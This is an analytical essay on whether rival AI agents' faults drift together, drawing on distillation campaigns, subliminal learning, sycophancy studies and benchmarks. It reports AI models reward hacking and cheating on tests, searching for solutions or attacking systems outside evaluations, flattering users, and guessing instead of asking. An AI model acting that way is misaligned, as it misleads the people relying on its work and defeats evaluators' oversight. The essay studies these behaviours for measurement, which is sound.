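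AI-written text could cause continuing drift, unlike old text, which stays the same, because people publish it online and developers then collect it to train the next generation of systems. As an invented example, suppose other influences give every new system a fault of size 10, and each system also inherits a fifth of the previous generation's fault through AI-written text. The fault rises from 10 to 12, then to 12.4, and settles at 12.5. If systems inherit half of it, it settles at 20, and if they inherit nine tenths, at 100. A steady share of AI text causes a limited rise, while a growing share could keep the fault rising for as long as the share grows. All the providers would be affected, since they collect many of the same pages. The real fractions would depend on how well developers filter what they collect.

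### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can also pick up a fault directly from a competitor through *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the output of another, usually a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but some also distil their rivals'. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

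Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) later described much larger campaigns. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported that Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar operation against OpenAI's models, which the company first detected in activity from early July. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts to people connected with Moonshot, which has denied developing its models through distillation.

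There is evidence that distillation is common beyond the accusations companies make against their competitors. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's Qwen. American companies distill competitors' models too. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that xAI had done this to some extent. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper's claim that the American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi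 K2.5 to generate early training data.

Accounts differ on how much the Chinese companies depend on copying. CyberScoop reported that US security agencies called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy. Two people familiar with the developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

Copying matters more for drift if it continues. A developer that copied a rival once would share the faults the rival had at the time, but the two could then diverge. If it copied every new version, it would take on later faults too. MiniMax seems to have been doing this. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

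### What passes from one model to another

The copiers mostly wanted skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools, but faults can be copied too. If a rival's model guessed at unmatched payments, a model trained on its answers would learn to guess too. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Training on such grades would have taught DeepSeek's model to produce the kind of answers Claude scored highly, even when Claude had not written them.

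A company can also copy a rival model's skills and still train its own model to follow different rules. Anthropic considers distilled models unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also found DeepSeek using Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish their own specification of how their models should behave. This is some reason to expect their systems to differ, but only where the specifications require different behavior and training achieves it. No provider of AI accounting systems is likely to ask for guessed entries, so this fault could appear in every provider's system, whatever its specification.

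Traits can even pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to those traits. Alex Cloud and colleagues named this effect *subliminal learning* in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud's team told one model, for example, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

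This is weak evidence for drift between the largest rivals. Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the two models shared a *base model*, the version that exists before the later stages of training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train their own, so a hidden trait should rarely pass from one company's model to another's. It might pass more easily between the models of two small accounting-software firms that both built on the same open model, if one firm trained on the other's output.

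Even between models with the same base, subliminal learning may be less general than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so the dispute is harder to settle for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect. In either case, a model can still learn a fault that is plainly visible in a competitor's answers.

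### Whether defences against copying stop the drift

Providers have commercial reasons to stop rivals from copying them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

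DeepSeek and Moonshot may have switched to copying OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences, according to a report relayed by IBTimes UK and based on anonymous sources. Tom's Hardware reports that some developers also buy records of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts. Changing the source could weaken the link between the copiers' models and Claude and strengthen their link to GPT-6 Astra.

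Even a large cut in copying might only delay shared drift. Suppose a leading provider and a follower both start with a loss of 0. The leader's loss rises by 2 per generation, and copying closes half the gap between the follower's loss and the leader's in each generation. After ten generations the leader's loss is 20 and the follower's is 18. If defences weaken copying tenfold, so that it closes a twentieth of the gap each generation, the follower's loss after ten generations is about 5.

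That delay is worthwhile, but the gap keeps growing, so a twentieth of it grows too. The follower's loss rises faster each generation until it is also rising by nearly 2 per generation. Defences would permanently slow this rise only if something else held the follower's loss down, such as corrections from its own accountants. A tenfold cut in harvested data might also weaken the copying by much less than tenfold, since a developer would presumably keep the most useful examples.

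### Shared graders, methods and benchmarks

Companies that never copy each other may still hire the same contractors to write and grade training examples, adopt the same published methods and compete on the same tests. If graders at several companies prefer confident answers over requests for more information, the companies' systems will all learn to ask less often. Evidence for this is mostly indirect, because companies seldom disclose who grades their models' answers or what instructions the graders follow.

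A benchmark can push rival developers in the same direction by rewarding guesses over questions. Suppose a test asks an agent to categorize 100 payments. The agent knows where 70 of them belong, and its best guess at each of the other 30 has a 40% chance of being right. If the test gives one mark for a correct entry and none for a wrong entry or a question, an agent that guesses scores 82 on average and one that asks scores 70. Any developer training for a high score would teach its agent to guess. If the test also deducted a mark for each wrong entry, guessing would score 64 on average and asking would still score 70.

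A test that rewards guessing pushes every provider's agents to guess more, until they guess at everything. The problem would keep growing only if providers moved on to harder tests with the same flaw. Fixing the scoring could also improve every provider's agents at about the same time. A new training method can likewise make several providers' agents suddenly better or worse if they adopt it in the same year.

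### AI systems that help build their successors

Developers use existing AI systems to write training examples, grade answers and test new models. If an AI grader gave high marks to complete ledgers even when some entries were guessed, a model trained on those marks would learn to guess. That model might then grade the next one in the same way, so the fault could last or grow for several generations without anyone intending it.

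When a company uses its older models to help train new ones, the resulting drift is mostly specific to that company, because its models inherit from their own predecessors. Subliminal learning is more relevant within a company than between rivals, since a new model and the older one that helped train it may well share the same base model. If each company's models inherit different faults, rival systems would become less alike, and customers would have more to gain by switching.

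Drift becomes shared across companies if they rely on the same outside model. Musk testified that it is "standard practice" to use other companies' AI systems to validate one's own, TechRound reported. If three companies checked their models with the same system, a fault it missed could survive in all three. If that system never changed, the fault might stay constant. It would keep growing only if later checking systems let more of it through. Checking models with AI could also reduce drift by finding errors that human testers missed.

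### Faults that customers like

Customers may reward the same fault at every provider. The best evidence concerns *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, four from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and seven that anyone can download. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In 2,000 cases where a Reddit forum's verdict was that the writer of a post had behaved badly, the models told the writer that they were not at fault 51% of the time on average.

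Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI system's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot felt 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to make amends. In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality and rated their likelihood of using the system again 13% higher. They mentioned the system's objectivity about as often when it flattered them as when it didn't.

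The experiments probably exaggerate how unpopular an honest chatbot would be. The researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and a more balanced one might have been almost as popular as the flattering one. Participants also reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they would have done. The eleven models were all tested between March and August 2025, so the results show that many providers shared the fault, but not that it was growing.

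If customers prefer a fault, switching raises the average loss, because they move towards providers with higher losses. The strength of switching, β, is then negative in the earlier formula for the change in average loss, m − βv. With m = 2, v = 25 and β = −0.1, the average loss rises by 4.5 per generation, compared with 2 if nobody switched.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in small trials had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off.

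The episode supports both sides of the argument. Ordinary approval ratings helped produce a fault that nobody intended, but public complaints led the company to reverse it quickly. The change was sudden, and users could compare the model with the version they had used a week earlier. A slow decline across all providers would be harder to notice. Flattery also existed before that update, since the GPT-4o answers that Cheng and colleagues used as flattering examples came from a version released in November 2024.

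### Training models to win an audience

El and James Zou tested this kind of pressure directly in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing versions, and another AI system played twenty audience members who chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winners. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version.

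The researchers counted an increase in harmful behaviour in nine of ten comparisons, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches to the original model's 56.2% of the time.

Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The largest, a 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, was from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading but hardly more successful, so winning customers cannot explain every change.

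The same pressure did not always move the two models in the same direction. The training that raised Qwen's social media disinformation to 4.79% lowered Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%, which made the models more alike. In the election messages, both models used more populist language, but the difference between them grew. Competing for the same audience can therefore cause common drift, but two models are too few to show how often it does. Each model was also trained only briefly, so the experiment does not show whether the harm would keep increasing.

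### Where competition helps and where it makes things worse

Competition reduces a shared fault when customers can see it and prefer a system without it. A provider can then win business by filtering its training text more carefully or paying for its own graders. It also has a reason to protect what makes its system different. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to Hindustan Times.

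Competition encourages companies that are behind to distill the leaders' models, though it also gives the leaders a reason to prevent this. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February targeted the abilities that most distinguished Claude from its competitors. A provider whose agent became noticeably better at handling unmatched payments could expect rivals to copy it, which would spread the improvement along with any faults in the copied answers.

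Competition strengthens a fault if customers mistake it for good service when choosing a provider. Flattery is the clearest example. Guessing could be another, since some tests reward it and customers may choose a model for its high score. Companies racing to release new models may also spend less time checking the AI systems that grade those models.

Guessing at unmatched payments could easily be one of these attractive faults. Suppose the finance director of the forty-person firm tries two agents on the same 100 payments. One posts all of them, 18 to the wrong account. The other posts 70 correctly and asks the director about the other 30. The director has to deal with the questions immediately, but may not discover the wrong entries until the end of the year. If enough customers choose the first agent, providers whose agents ask questions will lose business to those whose agents guess.

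## How similar rival systems are and whether they change together

Most research on how similar AI systems are compares them at a single date, which doesn't show whether they change together. Systems that give nearly the same answers today may have changed separately, and very different systems can get worse at the same time. Whether tolerated loss can keep rising depends on how the systems change over time, which far fewer researchers have measured.

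Providers A, B and C in the earlier example had losses of 10, 12 and 15. Suppose that a year later the losses are 18, 19 and 24, increases of 8, 7 and 9. The average increase, 8, is an estimate of the common drift c, and the differences from that average (0, −1 and 1) are the provider-specific drift e. A customer of A would stay, because A still has the lowest loss. If the losses had instead become 18, 12 and 9, the changes would be 8, 0 and −6, the average change would be less than 1, and the customer would move to C.

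A single number expresses the difference. For n providers, the common share of the movement is

n × (average change)² ÷ (sum of the squared changes).

The common share is 99% for changes of 8, 7 and 9, and 1% for changes of 8, 0 and −6. Unrelated changes rarely average exactly zero, so they will usually show some common share by chance. If the providers' changes are independent, equally variable and zero on average, the expected share is 1/n, or a third for three providers.

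Systems can also become more alike without drifting together. If the three losses moved from 10, 12 and 15 to 12, the providers would become equally good, but the changes would be 2, 0 and −3, and the common share would be only 3%. Losses of 5, 30 and 60 that each rose by 10 would remain far apart, even though the whole change was shared.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard hosted by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, such pairs picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if each had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the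 Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten choices, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

On HELM, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and pairs of more accurate models shared wrong answers more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

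They also simulated how such agreement affects someone who applies to several firms. Models rated résumés for the same job, and each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% received none. Some of that agreement is justified, because every firm should reject an unsuitable applicant.

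The models in these tests, which included Llama 3.1 and 3.2, are several generations old. Today's stronger models may agree even more, but the result on accuracy doesn't establish this, because it compares strong and weak models from the same period and doesn't track change over time.

In Spiro's forecasting study, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation. A user would have gained little by switching between the models. Their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), ranged from 0.161 to 0.183. The combined forecast of the people on Metaculus scored 0.084, so a user would have gained much more by switching to that.

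Models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that AI models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do. Models share preferences too. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic decided how much to invest in a startup whose pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. In all 16 runs, of 5,400 decisions each, the models favoured women and gave more money to founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from three less prestigious universities.

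### How much agreement is too much

A measured rate of agreement between models means little without a baseline for how often independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the conclusion can depend almost entirely on the choice of baseline.

The baseline of one third on HELM assumes that the three wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen. If one of them attracts 70% of all mistakes and the others 15% each, two models that err independently will choose the same answer about 54% of the time when both are wrong, not far below the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed. Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that allows some questions and answer choices to be harder than others. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

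That baseline can also hide real similarity, because it estimates how hard each question is from the models under study. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The similarity appeared once the researchers added models from other companies. If every model on the market had the same weakness, the method would classify the affected questions as hard and find nothing unusual. In their words, "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists". They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

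The forecasting correlations have a similar problem, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and say roughly 50% each time, with independent random variations of about 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, higher than that of any pair of models in the study. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 according to earlier research. That comparison is fair only if the errors in the earlier research also include the shared outcome.

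The baseline hardly matters to a customer deciding whether to switch. If a rival would make the same mistake on the same invoice, switching would not fix it, whether the cause is a shared blind spot or a difficult invoice. The cause matters for agency loss, however, because agency loss excludes errors due to limited ability. Multiple-choice exams and forecasting questions mostly test ability, so they are weak evidence about whether rival agents guess when they should ask.

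### Differences in conduct

AI systems from different providers behave very differently in tests of what they do when they cannot finish a task honestly or don't know the answer. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of *reward hacking*, meaning that a system gets a good score without really doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

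Even a 0.8% cheating rate may be too high for some uses. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents encounter opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent with 50 opportunities a day would cheat about twice a week at that rate, and 25 times a day at Grok's rate.

Which provider does best depends on the fault being tested. The tracker also tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, while an open model from Nvidia failed 94.3% of the time. Google therefore had the most secure model on this test and one of the worst for cheating on another. Each figure is for one model, and a company may sell several that behave quite differently.

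The size of the gaps also depends on the test. In September the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *CheatBench* (2026), which plants opportunities to cheat in coding, mathematical research, office work and other tasks. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5 looks nearly three times as dishonest on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's test, so comparing figures from the two tests cannot show how a system has changed over time.

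Models vary as widely in how often they guess, which is closer to the problem in the forty-person firm's ledger. The testing firm Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of the questions it failed to answer correctly to which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none. In the October 2026 version of the test, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). On the previous version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% (Artificial Analysis, September 2026).

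Two models can have the same rate but make different numbers of mistakes. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. A model that answers 80 correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 also has a rate of 50%, but it makes half as many mistakes. The rate separates how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer from how much it knows fairly well, but the customer's loss depends on both.

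Another test, BullshitBench, measures whether models object to 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in computer code will affect customer retention. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 clearly objected about 45% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-5.4. Anthropic's models did best, while OpenAI's and Google's more often answered as if the question made sense.

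These differences matter to customers now because someone whose provider guesses can find one that guesses less. But the differences do not show whether the whole market is getting better or worse, since cheating rates of 1%, 4% and 51% could all rise by ten points in the same year.

Rival systems can also share a fault to different degrees. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts to break the rules in its tests of hacking skill and, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reported them in every model examined. The methods varied widely. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the test. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and inferred that each developer's training methods matter a great deal. This gives some reason to doubt that progress alone will push every provider's cheating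 in the same direction.

### Successive models on the same test

Few studies have run the same test on successive models from several leading providers. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation and other conduct, but it did so at only one point in time and left tracking successive releases to future work.

Reports on Artificial Analysis's test give a partial record of how often models guess. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (February 2026) reported that Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In April, The Decoder reported rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 86% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's rate rose to 92% with its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September.

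Both of the large changes were improvements, so this record shows no sign of a shared decline. In the roughly seven months between them, a customer annoyed by OpenAI's guessing could have moved to Google, Anthropic or xAI, whose Grok 4.20 guessed about 22% of the time according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. The record is too patchy to estimate what share of the changes was common to the providers. It combines models run at different effort settings, and in October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the newest Gemini rates are not comparable with the older ones.

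Facchini's investment test comes closer to answering the question. It used identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026 and compared four providers' models with their successors. The table shows the advantage of founders from elite universities, first as the gap in average investment divided by the standard deviation of the amounts, then as the change in that gap in euros.

| Provider | Advantage in 2025 | Advantage in 2026 | Change | Change in euros |
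|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 0.34 | −0.13 | +8,000 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | −0.01 | −11,100 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | +0.53 | +43,600 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | +0.28 | −4,400 |

All four providers had the same preference in both years, but it did not change in the same way across them. On the standardised measure, the share of the changes common to all four is about 30%, barely above the 25% expected from unrelated providers. In euros it is about 16%. For OpenAI and Mistral, the change goes in opposite directions on the two measures. Mistral's newer model varied its investments much less, so its gap was slightly smaller in euros but much larger relative to the spread.

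Four changes in one preference are too few to rule out common drift, and they are noisy. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the standardised advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes were larger than OpenAI's change over the whole year. The preference also may not be a loss to the investor, since an elite education might predict success.

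The best data for splitting change into its two parts come from older, smaller models. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

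Applying the formula to each test and each step between generations, then adding up the results, gives a common share of 19%, compared with an average of 25% for four unrelated families. There is no sign here of a general movement, except on a test of social bias. Between the first and second generations, scores on that test rose by 15.5 points for Yi, 24.3 for Qwen and 6.5 for Mistral, and fell by only 1.4 for Gemma. At the next step, however, Qwen lost 22.0 points while Gemma gained 34.7.

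Fan and colleagues report that truthfulness scores fell by 3.1 points per step on average, but that average includes a single step in which Qwen's score fell by 26.6 points. The other seven steps average a slight gain of 0.3 points, so the overall average is not evidence of a shared decline.

These results provide little evidence about the largest providers. None of the models had more than 12 billion parameters, and some families changed size between generations. Fan and colleagues also matched the families by generation, not by date, so an influence that reached all developers in the same month could fall in different generation-to-generation steps for different families.

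Newer models from two large providers also changed unevenly. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well successive GPT and Claude models judged the quality of software requirements, written statements of what a program must do. Median accuracy was 0.65 for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.74 for Opus 4.7. Neither family improved steadily on every measure, and a model that caught more faulty requirements could also raise more false alarms.

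The evidence that rival systems agree is much stronger than the evidence that they drift together. The few repeated measurements provide some evidence against a large shared component of drift, but they cover too short a period and are too varied to rule out slow shared drift.

### A panel of providers and generations

A *panel study*, which measures the same group repeatedly, could settle much of this. For the accounting agents, researchers could create the records of several imaginary companies, including 1,000 payments that no one could match from the documents. An agent should ask about each of these payments, and its score would be the share it posts without asking. Researchers would test every new model from every major provider on the same payments. Any agent can ask a question, so the score would measure faithfulness and depend little on ability.

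People would have to set the correct responses in advance, because an AI grader might overlook faults it shared with the agents. Kim and colleagues found that when a model judges others by its own answers, it overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks shared mistakes as correct. A grader that gradually came to accept guessed entries could hide a shared decline.

The researchers would also have to begin before the models became unavailable. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same name and through the same service. It had favoured founders with French names over those with white American names by 0.30 standard deviations in the first test, but showed no preference a year later. A panel therefore needs dated records of which version gave each answer, and repeat runs a few weeks apart to measure ordinary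 variation.

If the test stays unchanged, its questions may leak into training data and make later models look better. Spiro flagged 27% of the forecasting questions as probably leaked. Researchers could keep the ledgers private, replace some each year, and run the current models on both old and new ledgers to link the two sets of scores.

Once the scores exist, the change at provider i in period t divides into three parts:

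change in loss = m + f(t) + e(i, t).

Here m is the steady common drift per period, f(t) is a temporary movement that all providers share, and e(i, t) is the movement specific to provider i. Separating m from f matters because only m can raise tolerated loss indefinitely. Providers can be perfectly correlated without any steady drift. For example, if every loss rises by 5 in one period and falls by 5 in the next, the common share is 100% but m is zero.

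Estimating m takes many periods of data. Suppose provider-specific changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, slightly less than the scores collected by Fan and colleagues imply, and shared temporary movements have a standard deviation of 3. With five providers, the average change in a period then has a variance of 3² + 10²/5 = 29. After ten periods the standard error of m is √(29/10), or about 1.7, so a drift of 2 points per period would be hard to distinguish from no drift, while a drift of 5 would be fairly clear. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take 29 periods, or about seven years of quarterly measurements. Even with an unlimited number of providers it would take nine periods, because the temporary movements affect all of them.

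The wait would be shorter if leading providers' systems vary less than the small open models did. With provider-specific changes of 4 points instead of 10, about twelve periods would be enough. Researchers would also need to try intervals of different lengths, because the large falls in guessing at Google and OpenAI look unrelated from quarter to quarter but over a year look like a common improvement that reached OpenAI later. A fault that spreads by copying could arrive with a similar delay.

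A panel should report both the average drift and the drift at the steadiest provider, which sets the minimum rate at which a customer's loss grows in the long run. Researchers should check the steadiest provider's figure on new ledgers, since that provider may have drifted least of the five by chance.

The panel should also include a few human bookkeepers who work through the same ledgers each period. Their results and fees would provide an estimate of the non-AI option h, which comparisons between AI systems cannot supply. If their error rate or fees rose, the firm's last alternative would be getting worse too.

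## What could stop a shared decline

A shared decline can stop if something pushes the loss back down, or if customers have an alternative that isn't declining. A *restoring force* is a downward push that gets stronger as the loss grows. Without one, the loss can become very large even if nothing in particular is driving it up.

### Drift with and without a restoring force

Suppose the loss that all providers share starts at zero and changes at random, with a standard deviation σ of 5 over one year. It can't fall below zero, because no agent can serve its principal better than a perfectly faithful one. After t years, the average loss is

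σ√(2t/π),

or about 8 after four years and 16 after sixteen. The rise slows down but never ends, and sooner or later the loss passes any fixed limit. In the earlier worked example, the principal did better without AI once the shared loss had risen by more than 50. Random changes of this size would take 100 years on average to produce such a rise.

A restoring force could reduce the loss at a rate κ of 0.5 per year. Apart from the random changes, a loss of 10 would then fall at a rate of 5 a year, and a loss of 2 at a rate of 1 a year. If the loss could go below zero, it would end up varying around zero with a standard deviation of σ/√(2κ), which is also 5. Because it can't, it would average about 4, and that average wouldn't grow. A loss of 50, ten standard deviations from zero, would practically never happen.

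A steady upward drift is worse in the long run than random changes, because it adds to the loss every year. The table shows the average loss in each case, with the steady drift set at 2 a year.

| Years | Random changes | Random changes, with restoring force | Steady drift | Steady drift, with restoring force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| 64 | 32 | 4 | 128 | 4 |

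With the restoring force, the steady drift stops at 4, because at that point the force removes 2 a year, the same amount the drift adds. The loss can therefore level off even if nobody finds the cause of the drift.

A correction of fixed size would not have this effect. If a provider's engineers could remove at most 1.5 of loss a year, however bad the service became, a drift of 2 a year would still increase the loss by 0.5 a year.

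### Keeping an older model

A customer could protect itself by keeping access to an older model, which no longer changes. Suppose the old model does work worth 100 and causes a loss of 10, while newer models do work worth 130. Switching back costs 5, so the old model would leave the customer with 85. The customer will therefore tolerate a loss of up to 45 from the new model, which is the 30 gained in capability plus the old loss of 10 and the switching cost of 5.

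This limit loosens as models improve. If the value of the work reached 200, the customer would tolerate a loss of up to 115. The customer's payoff would still never fall below 85, compared with 40 if it had to do without AI. Access to the old model preserves the payoff the customer already had but doesn't protect any later gains.

Those gains could be large. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Index points don't translate directly into value for a customer, so we can't use them to measure how fast the limit is loosening.

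An old model also makes a shared decline easier to see. If every new accounting agent guesses at unmatched payments, trying a rival won't reveal the problem, but running last year's model on the same ledger might. The old model will become less useful as tax rules and accounting software change, which lowers the 85.

Most customers cannot keep an old model because it runs on the provider's computers. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and it retired several recent ones 12 to 14 months after release. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models and will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access to a retired model. A hospital group might be able to afford this, but a forty-person firm probably could not.

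TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash automatically from December 1, so customers may not notice the change. A firm that had kept the older model as a safeguard would then be using Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in most of its runs in Gray Swan's tests.

Cost is the main obstacle to keeping old models available. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. It doesn't promise public access, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Claude Opus 3 is an exception and remains available to paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

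Demand for old models is also low. Shortly before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*. An old model can limit the loss even when nobody uses it, but a company that looks only at usage will see little reason to keep one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid this problem because their developers can't change or shut down a copy someone else is running. The UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged this advantage in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A downloaded model may start with faults it shares with other models, but it won't acquire new ones. The customer also gives up little capability at first, since the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones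 by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

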